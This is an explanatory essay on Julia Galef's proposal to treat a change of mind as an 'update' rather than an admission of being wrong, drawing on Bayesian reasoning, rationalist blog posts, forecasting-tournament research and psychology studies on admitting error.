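# “I updated” versus “I was wrong”: Julia Galef’s account of changing one’s mind

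## Rationalist sources and Galef’s early talks, 2007 to 2016

In *The Scout Mindset* (2021), the American writer Julia Galef proposes that people think of a change of mind as an update, a routine revision in light of new information. On this view, finding out that a belief was mistaken is not a failure, because beliefs ought to change as information comes in. The newsletter The Profile quotes her: “Discovering you were wrong is an update, not a failure.”

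Galef has a degree in statistics from Columbia, according to her biography on the video site Big Think. She hosts the podcast Rationally Speaking and co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that runs workshops on reasoning and decision-making. CFAR is part of the rationalist community, which grew up around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong and whose members try to improve their own reasoning. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Book Review: The Scout Mindset*, dates the community’s beginnings to about 2007. Its members say “update” where other people say “change my mind”. Galef also founded an organisation called the Update Project, according to a Long Now profile.

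The proposal contains several claims that are easy to accept as one. Galef holds that people who revise often and by small amounts tend to be accurate, and in chapter 10 of the book she points to superforecasters, the top scorers in a forecasting tournament. She also holds that the word “update” makes revising easier. Whether the word is fair to people who relied on the earlier view is a separate question. The probability theory behind the word is relevant only to the claim about accuracy.

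### Bayesian updating

Bayesian updating is the rule in probability theory for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In the easiest version, the new odds that the belief is true equal the old odds multiplied by the probability of seeing the evidence if the belief is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the belief is false.

Suppose a manager is 70% sure that a project will finish on time, which is odds of 7 to 3. The team misses an early deadline, and the manager judges that a miss like this is twice as likely on a project that will finish late as on one that will finish on time. The odds become 7 to 6, or about 54% (7 out of 13). If the team misses another deadline and the manager judges it to be equally strong evidence, the odds become 7 to 12, or about 37%.

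Over those few weeks the manager has gone from expecting the project on time to expecting it late, but it is hard to identify a moment when the manager was wrong. The original 70% estimate already included a 30% chance of a late finish. The second missed deadline lowered the estimate below 50%, but it changed the odds by the same factor as the first.

The rule the manager followed can also produce a large change in a single step. A curator is 99% sure that a letter is genuine (odds of 99 to 1), and a laboratory then finds that it contains an ink 100 times more likely to appear in a forgery than in a genuine letter. The odds drop to 99 to 100, or just under 50%, and few people would call that change routine.

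In an April 2016 interview with the podcast You Are Not So Smart, Galef said that some philosophers refuse to put a percentage on a one-off event. She said the number represents the odds at which a person would be willing to bet. Her test for whether something is evidence for a belief is to compare how likely it would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false. A driver who has a minor crash, for example, usually looks for and finds a plausible story in which the other car was to blame, and goes on feeling as good a driver as before. The story may well be true, but bad drivers have more crashes than good ones, so the driver's confidence should still fall a little.

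The starting probability matters as much as the evidence. Galef gives the example of a test that is right 90% of the time for a cancer that one person in 1,000 has. Many doctors guess that a positive result means a 70% or 80% chance of having the cancer, but the actual chance is under 1%.

The same arithmetic also implies that today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities one expects to hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose teams miss the first deadline on 40% of punctual projects and 80% of late ones. Beforehand, the manager should see a 52% chance of a miss, which would lower the belief to 54%, and a 48% chance of a deadline met, which would raise it to 87.5%. The weighted average is the manager's original 70%. If the ink appears in 90% of forgeries and 0.9% of genuine letters, the curator's test had about a 98% chance of raising the belief from 99% to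 99.9%, and a 2% chance of cutting it to 50%. People who are nearly certain of something should expect most tests to raise their confidence slightly and an occasional one to lower it sharply.

Nobody can count every possible result in favour of the same belief. In the Big Think clip *Julia Galef on Bayes' Rule*, Galef tells how the California politician Earl Warren testified to Congress during the Second World War that Japanese Americans were a threat. When someone pointed out that there had been no sign of subterfuge, Warren replied that this made him more suspicious, since it suggested that a secret attack was being prepared. But if signs of sabotage would have raised his suspicion, their absence should have lowered it.

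The rule also means that anyone who can already foresee being argued down should come down now.

### Small steps and “Oops”

In 2007, LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote two posts about how to give up a belief, and on a quick reading their advice conflicts.

In *Update Yourself Incrementally*, Yudkowsky complains that people treat debate as war, so a single contrary fact seems to threaten their whole position. He gives the example of a theory that a coin lands heads 95% of the time. The theory predicts tails on one toss in twenty, so a single tail doesn't refute it. (One tail divides the theory's odds against a fair coin by ten, while nineteen heads multiply them by nearly 200,000.) Yudkowsky advises lowering one's confidence a little after contrary evidence and waiting for more. Supporting evidence will soon raise the probability again if the theory is true, and if it is false, the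 reader shouldn't want it anyway. He thinks it silly to dread a downward revision, because anyone who investigates must expect, on average, as much movement down as up.

*The Importance of Saying “Oops”* has a much harsher tone. Yudkowsky had been reading a history of Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. As he tells it, the executives never admitted to a large mistake. When a catastrophe forced them to change a policy, they called the old one a good idea that hadn’t worked out and looked for a way to hide the damage on the balance sheet. Even after the bankruptcy, former chief executive Jeff Skilling testified to Congress that Enron had been a great company.

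Yudkowsky then turns to his own case. He had grown up on what he calls Traditional Rationality, which taught that a decent arguer gives way to the evidence eventually but put little stress on doing so quickly. It had not saved him from a large mistake, which he doesn’t describe. He later saw that he had retreated by “a series of small concessions”, each time admitting as little as he could bear to, and that he could have moved much faster by simply screaming “Oops!” He argues that people who admit only small local errors make only small local changes, and he would rather take one large loss than many small ones. The LessWrong Wiki’s entry on “Oops” repeats the post’s central lines.

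The posts mostly don't conflict, because they deal with different situations. The manager with one missed deadline should not declare "Oops", and the curator, whose odds have collapsed, should not spread the admission over a year. *Update Yourself Incrementally* also ends with a collapse of this kind. Contrary evidence keeps arriving, support is slow to come, and the reader finally sees where the evidence points. Yudkowsky then advises against making excuses and suggests celebrating with champagne or a pizza.

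The rule about expected future beliefs helps distinguish honest small steps from grudging ones, because the next grudging step is predictable. When a person has taken in all the evidence so far, the next revision could go either way. Yudkowsky's concessions all went the same way, and if he could have guessed that another was coming, his stated belief was already too high. A run of downward steps isn't enough to show that they were grudging, since the manager made two in a row and both were correct.

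Some of the disagreement remains. Strictly, an update is a response to new evidence. Enron's executives could have seen their trouble much earlier, and Yudkowsky wanted them to say that the policy had been “a mistake from the beginning”. Someone can properly revise a probability without ever asking why they had put it at 99%.

In her 2016 interview, Galef gave a psychological reason to worry about that. Some AI programs store beliefs in a Bayes net, a web of linked probabilities in which changing one immediately updates all the related ones. People don't work like this, she said, and would be paralysed if they did, so they can keep a belief long after they stop trusting its source. When a decision depends on a belief, she looks for where the belief came from and checks whether she still trusts the source. Without such a check, a person can sincerely update on one point but keep all the beliefs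 that were based on it, which is close to what Yudkowsky meant by local patches. She also warned about the “fallacy of gray”, the move from “nothing is certain” to “everything is equally uncertain”, which in her experience people make when the evidence against them is strong.

### Galef’s talks and exercises

Galef was writing about the wish to change one’s mind before CFAR existed. *New Rationality Blog*, a LessWrong announcement from April 2011, introduced Measure of Doubt, the blog she ran with her brother Jesse, and listed that wish among her regular subjects. Her 2012 video, “How to Want to Change Your Mind”, treated the difficulty as one of motivation, as the word “want” indicates. The later idea depends on this, because a new name for a change of mind doesn’t help a person who simply lacks information.

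That year she also spoke at Skepticon 5, a skeptics' conference. *Transcript of Julia Galef's Talk at Skepticon 5* opens with the story of George Orwell, who as a young officer in Burma shot an elephant he knew was harmless, because a crowd of about 2,000 expected it and he was afraid of looking a fool. Galef's remedy at this stage was to change the crowd, and she said CFAR was building a culture that rewards and applauds people for changing their minds. She retold Richard Dawkins's story of an elderly Oxford zoologist who had long maintained that the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells, was an illusion. When a visiting American presented strong evidence that it was real, the old man walked to the front, shook the visitor's hand, thanked him and said, "I have been wrong these 15 years," and the hall burst into applause.

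The story fits awkwardly with Galef's later reframe, because the professor says plainly that he was "wrong" and for how many years. The response of the people in the room makes the admission bearable and, for Galef, admirable.

Galef presented the Bayesian half of the idea in a talk called “How to Change Your Mind”, which she gave to the CMU Humanists in October 2013. According to the abstract, the talk would cover Bayesianism as a theory of how one should change one’s mind, along with techniques to “un-stick” opinions. She used the title again in 2014 at TAM, another skeptics’ conference, and *How to Change Your Mind (Julia Galef)*, a blog post from that August, includes the recording. In the Big Think clip on Bayes’ rule, she says that people, herself included, usually stick to a belief until the contrary evidence is overwhelming, whereas someone steeped in the rule lets confidence go up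 and down all the time. This makes changing one’s mind routine rather than a rare defeat, which is in substance what she proposed in 2021.

In the 2016 interview, she also gave a good argument for the habit. A committed Democrat might learn that the economy is doing better under a Republican president, or that a friend with sound judgment votes Republican. Either fact is slight evidence for the other side. Someone who dismisses each such fact because it isn't decisive will never notice when two years of them have added up. This argument, which is about accuracy, is the strongest one for small steps in her early work. But she said she leaves the vast majority of her beliefs alone and saves the effort for significant decisions.

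Other Big Think clips deal with pride. In one, Galef says that conceding a point is an investment in being taken seriously later. In another, she accepts that people will always want to feel pleased with themselves in an argument and suggests that they take pride in weighing the other side fairly, whoever turns out to be right. A Patheos blog post, *Conceding a Point is Not a Slippery Slope*, argues from probability that even someone heading for the truth will sometimes move away from it for a while, so conceding one piece of evidence need not be humiliating. The investment Galef describes works only if the listener notices the concession, however.

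The surprise journal of 2014, in which Galef wrote down whatever surprised her and why, comes closest to the reframe. In a Slate article, Galef (2015) explained that people are always making predictions without knowing it, and that surprise is the sign that one of them has failed. Lifehacker Australia reports an example from her own life. Her ratings as a teacher were lower than her colleagues', and she concluded that she had been overconfident and had not been taking feedback on board. She said that admitting a mistake even to oneself is stressful because it feels like admitting to stupidity or bad judgment, whereas hunting for surprises appealed to her curiosity. According to Idealist Careers' *The Surprise Journal*, calling an error a "surprise" softens the blow.

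By 2014 Galef was already using a different word for error to make it easier to face. Her evidence that this helped was her own experience. Nobody compared people who kept the journal with people who didn't, and keeping it also involves stopping, writing and looking for causes, any of which might help whatever the entries are called. "Surprise" is also a narrower word than "update", because it refers to the moment when the evidence arrives, and a person can record a surprise without revising any belief.

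Her February 2016 TEDxPSU talk, *Why you think you’re right*, made feeling central. It has about 8 million views, according to TED’s page. Galef contrasts soldier mindset, reasoning that defends what one already believes or wants to believe, with scout mindset, the motivation to see things as they are. Her example is the Dreyfus affair. In 1894 French officers convicted Alfred Dreyfus, a Jewish captain, of spying for Germany on very thin evidence; when a search of his home turned up nothing, they concluded that he had hidden the proof. Colonel Picquart, himself an anti-Semite, later found that the spying had continued while Dreyfus was in prison and that another officer’s handwriting matched the incriminating memo far better. His superiors answered that a second spy must have learned to copy Dreyfus’s handwriting. Picquart took ten years to clear Dreyfus.

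Galef says that scouts are curious and “grounded”, meaning that their self-worth does not depend on being right about any particular topic. They can find out that they may be mistaken without concluding that they are bad or stupid. Galef had spent years teaching Bayes’ rule, but she argues that what people most need is to learn to feel “proud instead of ashamed” when they notice a possible error, more than instruction in logic or probability. She says that researchers have found these traits to predict good judgment, and that she has seen the same anecdotally, but she names no study. Even if the traits do go with good judgment, that would not show that trying to feel proud improves a person’s judgment.

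Galef also differs from Yudkowsky on pride. In the “Oops” post, he told readers not to become proud of admitting errors, since it is surely better to get things right the first time. Galef takes pride in noticing the error, which is not quite what he was warning against, but a person who enjoys noticing errors could easily come to enjoy admitting them. In the book she settled on “update”, a less emotional word than “proud” or “Oops”.

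## The 2021 chapter and the forecasting research behind it

Chapter 10 of Galef's *The Scout Mindset* is called “How to Be Wrong”. She first uses superforecasters to argue that people with good judgment revise their views often and learn from their errors. She then contrasts updating with admitting a mistake in the fourth of the chapter's five parts. The forecasting research bears much more directly on the earlier advice than on this contrast.

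### How to be wrong

The chapter begins by advising readers to change their minds a little at a time. Galef draws this advice from the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored people's forecasts of world events and studied the best forecasters. These "superforecasters" adjust their estimates slightly as news comes in. A reviewer on the discussion forum The Motte, summarising the chapter, compares them to captains steering a ship.

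According to *Outline of Galef’s “Scout Mindset”*, a summary posted on LessWrong, Galef says that many people respond to a wrong prediction with an excuse, such as “I was almost right”, whereas superforecasters review their method to see what the error can teach them about forecasting.

Her third point is that such a lesson can be valuable even when the subject is trivial. In The Last Word on Nothing's *Learning to Think Like a Scout*, an interview about the book, Galef describes how the science journalist Bethany Brookshire tweeted that a male scientist had addressed her as "Ms." that morning and a female scientist as "Dr.", and that she often saw this pattern. The tweet went viral. Brookshire then checked her old emails, found no significant pattern (the slight difference ran the other way) and published a correction. When she asked herself why she had been wrong, she decided that the latest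 emails had probably influenced her too much. Giving too much weight to recent events can distort almost any judgment, including those that matter more than how scientists address one journalist.

The fourth part contains the argument for thinking in terms of “updating”. In steps, it goes like this:

1. People should feel contrite about an old belief only if they were negligent in holding it.
2. They were negligent if they followed a method they should have known was bad, or were wilfully blind, stubborn or careless.
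3. New information can show that a belief was false without showing that anyone was negligent.
4. So finding out that a belief was false is not, by itself, a reason for contrition.

Galef concludes that changing one's mind can be “routine” and “low-key”, and tells readers they “may find that it takes a lot of friction out of the process”.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it is easy to overstate, because “I was wrong” can mean either that a belief was false or that the speaker was at fault for holding it. Galef is writing about fault when she says that reaching a new conclusion “doesn’t mean you were wrong to believe differently in the past”. Someone who made a blameless error can still truthfully say “I was wrong”, meaning that the belief was false.

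Galef does not ask people to stop saying "I was wrong". She writes of the language of updating that "you don't necessarily need to speak this way", and expects the benefit to come from thinking this way. *Metaphors & Mindsets* (2021), a review in Skeptic, goes further and says she suggests that people "drop the whole 'wrong' confession". On the podcast The Jordan Harbinger Show, she gave a plain confession by President Lincoln as an example of scout mindset. During the American Civil War, General Grant secured an important city with a manoeuvre that Lincoln had thought was a terrible idea. Lincoln wrote to Grant, unprompted, to say that Grant had been right and he had been wrong.

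In the same interview, Galef said she applies the negligence condition to herself by asking whether she made a good call given the information and time she had. If she did, she sees no reason to feel bad, but if she was negligent, she thinks she should feel a little bad, without endless self-reproach. She said she cringes when people who share her outlook turn it into “It’s never bad to be wrong”, a blanket excuse. She knows that people can fool themselves about negligence too, so she checks whether she ever finds herself negligent, since someone who never says “I screwed that one up” is probably not being honest.

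That check is useful but weak, since a person could pass it by confessing to small lapses and excusing large ones. One bad result is also weak evidence against a method. A forecaster who correctly gives many events a 90% chance will still miss about one in ten. Judging whether a miss was negligent requires examining the reasoning behind it or a long record of similar forecasts.

One of the chapter's model examples is *Preschool: I Was Wrong* (2018), a post by Scott Alexander on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. Alexander had read studies showing that preschool does not raise children's academic skills or IQ, and had concluded that preschool programmes were useless, including Head Start, the American programme for poor families. He then looked at research on later outcomes, which suggested that children who had been to preschool stayed in school longer, got better jobs and committed less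 crime.

Alexander calls this “a big update for me”, but adds that after a change of this size it is “important to publicly admit error before going on to justify yourself”. He writes, “I was wrong about Head Start,” before offering what he cheerfully calls self-justifications and excuses. He couldn’t remember ever publishing the old view, so his readers may not have known he held it. The change also makes him less confident that genes explain most differences between people, and more willing to support universal preschool.

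The post shows that a person can think of a change as an update and still say “I was wrong”. It is less clear that Alexander passes the negligence test. As he points out, the early studies were accurate, but they measured academic ability, and he had concluded from “no academic gains” that preschool was “useless”. He had also taken the public’s support for preschool as proof that people didn’t care about science. Later findings exposed the gap in his reasoning, but a careful reader could have noticed it earlier.

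In the last part of the chapter, Galef argues that people who never change their minds are doing something wrong, because they should be learning as they go. She writes that knowing one is fallible sets expectations and makes errors easier to accept, though it does not prevent them.

### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasting research can test the claim that people who make frequent, small revisions are more accurate. IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers and asked them questions such as whether Angela Merkel would win Germany's 2013 election, as its former researcher Pavel Atanasov recalls in Scientific American's *How the Best Forecasters Predict Events Such as Election Outcomes*. After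 each season, the project called the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters".

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible answers, the score is 2 × (1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave to the correct answer. Scores run from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

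Forecasters do best under this formula by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes the chance is 70% can expect a score of 0.42 for forecasting 70%, 0.5 for forecasting 50% and 0.6 for forecasting 100%. The project also scored forecasts daily, carrying each one forward until the forecaster changed it, so an out-of-date forecast continued to worsen the forecaster's score.

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) used over 400,000 of the tournament's forecasts, on almost 500 questions. Their main analysis covers 515 people who worked alone and revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. They measured how often people changed a forecast, how large the changes were, and how often people re-entered the same number.

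The paper illustrates the measures with an imaginary forecaster estimating the chance that Bashar al-Assad will cease to be president of Syria by May 2020. She starts at 25%, later enters 25% again, rises to 45% and then drops to 9%. Her frequency is three, because the measure counts the first forecast but not the repeated one. One of her four entries is a repeat, so her share of repeats is 25%. Her revisions were 20 and 36 percentage points, an average of 28. Assad was still in office at the deadline, so her first revision took her further from the truth. Her three different forecasts score 0.125, 0.405 and 0.016, where lower is better.

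Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each forecaster's questions into two halves and used the forecaster's habits on one half to predict accuracy on the other. They repeated this with 50 different splits. A forecaster with no training and average habits had a predicted Brier score of 0.36. The table gives the predicted score when one habit is a standard deviation below or above average and the others stay the same.

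| Habit | Below average | Predicted score | Above average | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different forecasts per question | 1.1 | 0.39 | 2.8 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a revision | 10 points | 0.33 | 31 points | 0.39 |
| Share of entries repeating the old forecast | 1% | 0.35 | 37% | 0.37 |

The benefits of the habits also add up. When the researchers divided people into four groups, those who made small, frequent revisions had an average score of 0.29, compared with 0.43 for those who made large, infrequent ones.

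“Frequent” is relative here, since the average forecaster changed an answer only about once while a question was open, typically for nearly three months. Superforecasters made about five different forecasts per question, and their average revision was 11 points, compared with 20 in the main sample. Among superforecasters, smaller revisions still went with better scores, but the link between frequent revision and better scores was weaker and no longer statistically significant, so revising more often may stop helping beyond some point.

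These results support Galef's first piece of advice as a description of accurate forecasters. They are especially useful for judging people who don't yet have a track record. When Atanasov and colleagues controlled for past accuracy, the link between accuracy and the frequency of updates weakened by about half, and the link between accuracy and the size of updates weakened by about three-quarters.

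### Small steps and good first guesses

Atanasov and colleagues warn against advising people to take smaller steps. When they scored first and last forecasts separately, they found that people who took small steps were more accurate from the start but had lost most of that advantage by the last forecast. Frequent revisers were no more accurate than anyone else at the start, but they were clearly more accurate at the end.

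Small steps are therefore partly a sign that the forecaster was nearly right already. If the evidence supports 15%, someone who starts at 20% has little to correct, but someone who starts at 70% needs a large revision, and moving only five points would prolong the error. Yudkowsky regretted a similar mistake in his “Oops” post.

The researchers tested this by recalculating people's forecasts with every revision up to 30% larger or smaller. The Assad forecaster would have gone from 25% to 51% and then to about 4% with revisions 30% larger, or to 39% and then to about 14% with revisions 30% smaller. Across all forecasters, making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved the last forecast's score by an average of 0.3%, and making them smaller worsened it by up to 4%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. Even people who already made small revisions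 would have done slightly better with larger ones.

Another test in the paper seems to point the other way. The Bayesian rule about expected future beliefs also limits how much a forecast should move in total. For someone who starts at probability *p* and ends up certain, the squared movements should add up, on average, to *p* × (1 − *p*). The limit for the Assad forecaster is about 0.19, and her squared movements add up to 0.18, counting the last step from 9% to zero. People who took large steps exceeded their limits by an average of 0.074, and people who took small steps by only 0.006.

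So forecasters moved around too much, yet most would have benefited from larger revisions. Bad first forecasts could explain both findings. Someone who starts at 5% when the evidence supports 30% has to move much more than they would if 5% were a sound estimate, and may still not move far enough.

The training experiment shows that these habits can change. The project randomly assigned about half of the forecasters to roughly an hour of training. They learned to look up how often similar events had happened, to average conflicting sources and to update on new information, but nobody told them to make small revisions. The training improved accuracy by 8% to 10%. Trained forecasters also made 12% smaller revisions and revised 15% more often, though the difference in frequency fell just short of statistical significance.

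Atanasov and colleagues estimated that smaller revisions accounted for 29% of the gain from training, with an uncertainty range of 9% to 55%. More frequent revisions accounted for 17%, with a range that includes zero. These estimates are less certain than the finding that training worked, because participants were randomly assigned to training but not to a size of revision. If people who look up past cases make better first forecasts, they will also need smaller revisions, and the analysis will attribute some of the benefit of those better first forecasts to the smaller revisions.

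The kind of question matters too. About 92% of the questions depended on timing, usually on whether something would happen by a certain date, and in most cases nothing changed. As a deadline approaches without news, it often makes sense to lower the probability slightly every week or so. On the other questions, the size of people's revisions did not reliably predict their accuracy, although only 165 forecasters had answered enough of them. The researchers also caution that their results may not apply to fields such as drug trials, where news is rare and each result can greatly change the forecast.

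The study's closest measure of scout mindset was a questionnaire on "actively open-minded thinking", which covers people's willingness to look for and consider contrary evidence. High scorers revised their forecasts more often, but not in smaller steps. Their scores did not help predict accuracy once the analysis included intelligence, political knowledge and the three habits. Open-mindedness may still improve accuracy by making people revise more often, but the analysis would attribute that benefit to the frequency of revision.

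This research does not test Galef's claim about the word "update". The forecasters entered probabilities, and the study did not measure what they called a revision or how it felt. Most of them were Americans answering questions about other countries, and the researchers suggest that a question about Zimbabwe's leadership stirs less passion than one about American politics. Galef's reframe is meant for people whose pride is at stake, so a tournament that involves little pride is a poor test of it.

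### Anecdotes and a change of mind

The Motte's reviewer gives the book four stars out of five and says its biggest weakness is that it is "told almost exclusively through anecdotes". One is about Steven Callahan, who survived alone on the Atlantic after his boat sank. Galef thinks he survived partly because he held off despair without deceiving himself. The reviewer asks how many people did exactly what Callahan did and died. The same problem affects the stories about admitting error. People praised Brookshire's correction, but those who lost a job or a friend after correcting themselves are less likely to appear in a book that recommends admitting error.

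Scott Alexander, who knows Galef personally, thinks the later part of the book works by a benign kind of peer pressure, telling story after story of admirable people who changed their minds (from his Astral Codex Ten review). This may teach an attitude effectively, but it cannot show how often the attitude helps.

Alexander also explains why thinking in probabilities should help. In his view, going from 90% to 70% is no more wrong or embarrassing than going from 60% to 40%, though only the second change crosses the line between believing and disbelieving. Under Bayes' rule, however, the first change takes evidence nearly four times as likely if the belief is false as if it is true, while the second takes evidence a little over twice as likely. A 20-point fall from high confidence is therefore a bigger revision than the same fall from near 50%, and a better reason to ask where the confidence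 came from.

Mike Smith, in Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* (2023), reports Galef's claim more modestly than most, saying that thinking of a change of mind as an update lessens the sting without removing it. He adds that it helps to have admitted uncertainty beforehand. This benefit is easier to explain than the effect of the word "update", because a person who said "70%" in public has already told everyone that they might be mistaken.

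Galef changed her own mind while writing the book. She told The Last Word on Nothing that her first draft treated scout mindset as always better than soldier mindset. After a lot of thought and many conversations, she decided she couldn't defend this. The published book makes a weaker claim, that people would be better off with more scout mindset and less soldier mindset than they have by default. This claim is easier to believe but harder to test, because it depends on how much of each a person has to begin with.

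## Later evidence and the objection about accountability

Galef expects the language of updating to make changing one's mind easier. Part of the difficulty is fear of what other people will think, and psychologists have tested how well founded that fear is.

### How people judge an admission

Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had tried and failed twice to reproduce a finding. For some, the finding was one of their own that they were proud of; for others, it was someone else's. In the scenario, the original scientist then either wrote online, "in light of the evidence, it looks like I was wrong about the effect," or wrote that they still thought the effect was real. Participants answered 15 questions about the damage to that scientist's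 reputation, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher is worse.

People who imagined their own finding failing expected damage of 2.87, while people judging someone else expected 2.24. Those judging someone else expected less damage for a scientist who admitted the error (2.09) than for one who didn't (2.38). People imagining their own case expected an admission to make almost no difference (2.85 versus 2.90).

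The gap between 2.87 and 2.24 may make the fear seem more needless than it is. One group predicted what other scientists would think, while the other reported what they themselves would think. People may describe themselves as more generous than their colleagues. Many participants also came through Twitter, where supporters of replication may have been over-represented. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology* cites a survey of Americans as a sign that scientists' fears may be justified. The comparison between admitting error and refusing to admit it is sounder, because everyone judging someone else answered the same questions.

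The result mostly holds outside science. Fetterman and colleagues (2022), in *When You Are Wrong on Facebook, Just Admit It*, showed 679 people a staged argument about an invented food additive, in which one user clearly had the better evidence. The other user then admitted the error, refused to admit it or (in three of the four experiments) said nothing more. In three of the four experiments, observers thought better of the user who admitted the error, and the pooled effect was moderate (a correlation of 0.20).

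In the experiment that found no effect, the losing user wrote, "I was wrong and you were right," and some participants took this as sarcasm. For the last two experiments, the researchers rewrote the post so that the user first said they had read the sources and found the evidence strong, then conceded. The benefit reappeared, but the rewrite may not be the reason, because the same blunt wording had worked in the first experiment.

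Refusing to admit error may damage trust more than admitting it builds trust. In the second study in *No harm in being self-corrective* (Altenmüller and colleagues, 2021), compared with a neutral control, participants had less trust in researchers who presented their findings as fixed and definite, but no more trust in those who were openly self-critical.

Politicians benefit too when the error is factual. *The Reputational Impact of Wrongness Admission by a Politician* (Henderson, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 736 participants. The first used an invented politician, and the others used Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Participants rated a politician who admitted a mistake as warmer and more competent than one who refused, and supported that politician more. Neither the politician's party nor the participant's ideology made a significant difference.

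People react differently when the position a leader abandons is a moral one. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, studied reactions to leaders who changed their minds after taking a moral or a pragmatic stand. Brooke Adams, writing for Kreps's university, says the issues were the death penalty and same-sex marriage, and that audiences saw leaders who changed a moral position as hypocrites even when they agreed with the new one. Leaders fared better if they tied the change to an experience that had transformed them and, to a lesser extent, if they blamed circumstances beyond their control. A moral stance sounds like a promise, and new information doesn't release people from most promises. Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, objects that such studies leave out the details people normally use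 to tell a real change of mind from pandering.

The nearest thing to a test of "I updated" also comes from politics. Robison's *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning* (2016) reports two experiments, with 1,550 and 1,078 American adults. In the second, participants read about a member of Congress who had switched position on a patent bill. The member cited new information, appealed to conscience or gave no reason. Across the two experiments, switching without an explanation lowered people's opinion of the politician, and a satisfactory explanation removed most or all of the loss. Robison also describes an earlier experiment in which people thought less of a fictional president for backing down from a commitment to enter a foreign conflict, unless the president said new information was the reason.

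These politicians gained by giving a reason. A bare "I've updated" is more like the unexplained switch. None of these experiments compared citing new information with saying "I was wrong". In both the scientists' admission and the rewritten Facebook post, the speaker pointed to the evidence and then conceded the error.

No published experiment appears to have compared "I updated" with "I was wrong" while keeping the evidence and the new view the same. Galef's claim about the word is therefore untested, both for the speaker's feelings and for the audience's reaction. The studies do undermine one reason for wanting a softer word, because saying "I was wrong" about a matter of fact usually harms the speaker less than refusing to say it.

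### How it feels to admit or refuse

People still often refuse to admit an error. Fetterman and colleagues cite a diary study in which 43% of participants refused when they had the chance.

One explanation is that refusing to apologise feels good. *Refusing to apologize can have psychological benefits* (Okimoto, Wenzel and Hedrick, 2013) found that people who refused to apologise had higher self-esteem and felt more powerful and truer to their values. In the first of its two studies, 228 adults recalled upsetting someone and then apologising, refusing to apologise or doing neither, according to IOL's *Why people don't say sorry*. People probably refuse most often when they think they did nothing wrong, which could explain the result by itself. But the researchers also had people write an email either apologising or refusing to, assigned at random according to GBH's *Why Not Apologizing Makes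 You Feel Better* (2013), and refusing felt better there too.

These studies concern harm to another person, and most changes of mind harm nobody. But someone who says "I updated" after giving bad advice also hasn't apologized, and some of their relief could come from avoiding the apology. If so, saying "I updated" would make things easier for the speaker but worse for the listener.

Research on apologies also offers Galef some support. The Association for Psychological Science's *Why 'Sorry' Seems to Be the Hardest Word* describes an experiment in which teaching people to see personality as changeable helped them accept responsibility, because they could treat the apology as a chance to grow. A new way of thinking about error can evidently make it easier to admit, though these people were still apologising.

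Scientists who keep quiet about their errors give reasons besides embarrassment. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which invited psychologists to declare publicly that they had lost confidence in one of their own findings because of a mistake for which they took responsibility. The project received 13 statements. The team also surveyed 316 scientists anonymously, and 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. About 12% had a case that would have met the project's strict criteria. Only 17% of the cases were on the public record.

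Among those who had stayed silent, 68% said they weren't sure enough, 46% said the finding had attracted little attention, and 33% said they might hurt their co-authors' feelings. Only 24% were worried about how others would see it, though people may under-report this worry and the sample was not representative. The language of updating could most help the 68% who weren't sure enough. A scientist whose confidence has fallen from 90% to 60% can say so, whereas "I was wrong" would claim too much.

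### The accountability objection

Even if saying "I updated" makes revising easier, it may also let people escape responsibility, because it can hide that a definite claim has failed. An analyst who said "the bill will pass" and now says "I've updated on the bill" reports a change of belief but leaves the audience to work out that the claim was false. (An analyst who gave the bill a 70% chance made no definite claim and is accountable only for that probability.) Galef's negligence condition doesn't excuse this omission, because it determines only whether the analyst should feel contrite.

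The psychologist Dana Carney has used both kinds of language. She co-authored a well-known study claiming that certain postures, or "power poses", make people more confident. In 2016 she announced, "I do not think the effect is real", as Elassad recounts in *10 Times Scientists Admitted They Were Wrong*. Later, after a new analysis found some effect on people's feelings of power, she described herself as doubtful but "wide open to updating her beliefs (again)". Her view of the original claim is clear from the 2016 statement, but readers would have had to guess it from the later one alone.

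Another complaint is that speakers judge their own negligence. "I updated" implies that the speaker received new information, but sometimes the old information was enough. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman told readers that "disbelief is not an option" about studies of social priming, the idea that subtle cues alter people's behaviour. Critics later showed in a blog post how weak the evidence was. Kahneman replied that he should have known better: "I knew all I needed to know to moderate my enthusiasm." He had already known about the small samples and implausibly large effects, so by Galef's standard he had been careless.

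Christopher Chabris describes a similar case in one of the 13 statements collected by Rohrer and colleagues. For a study of chess masters' brains published in 1992, he analysed the data in many ways and reported the most favourable result. When a reviewer asked for about ten more analyses, he and his co-author declined, telling the editor that so many tests on the same data would make the results meaningless. Chabris now offers this exchange as evidence that people already knew the danger at the time.

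Kahneman and Chabris judged themselves strictly, but someone less candid could apply the same condition and always conclude that they had met it. Galef guards against this by checking whether she ever finds herself negligent. A stronger safeguard is to publish enough of the reasoning for other people to judge.

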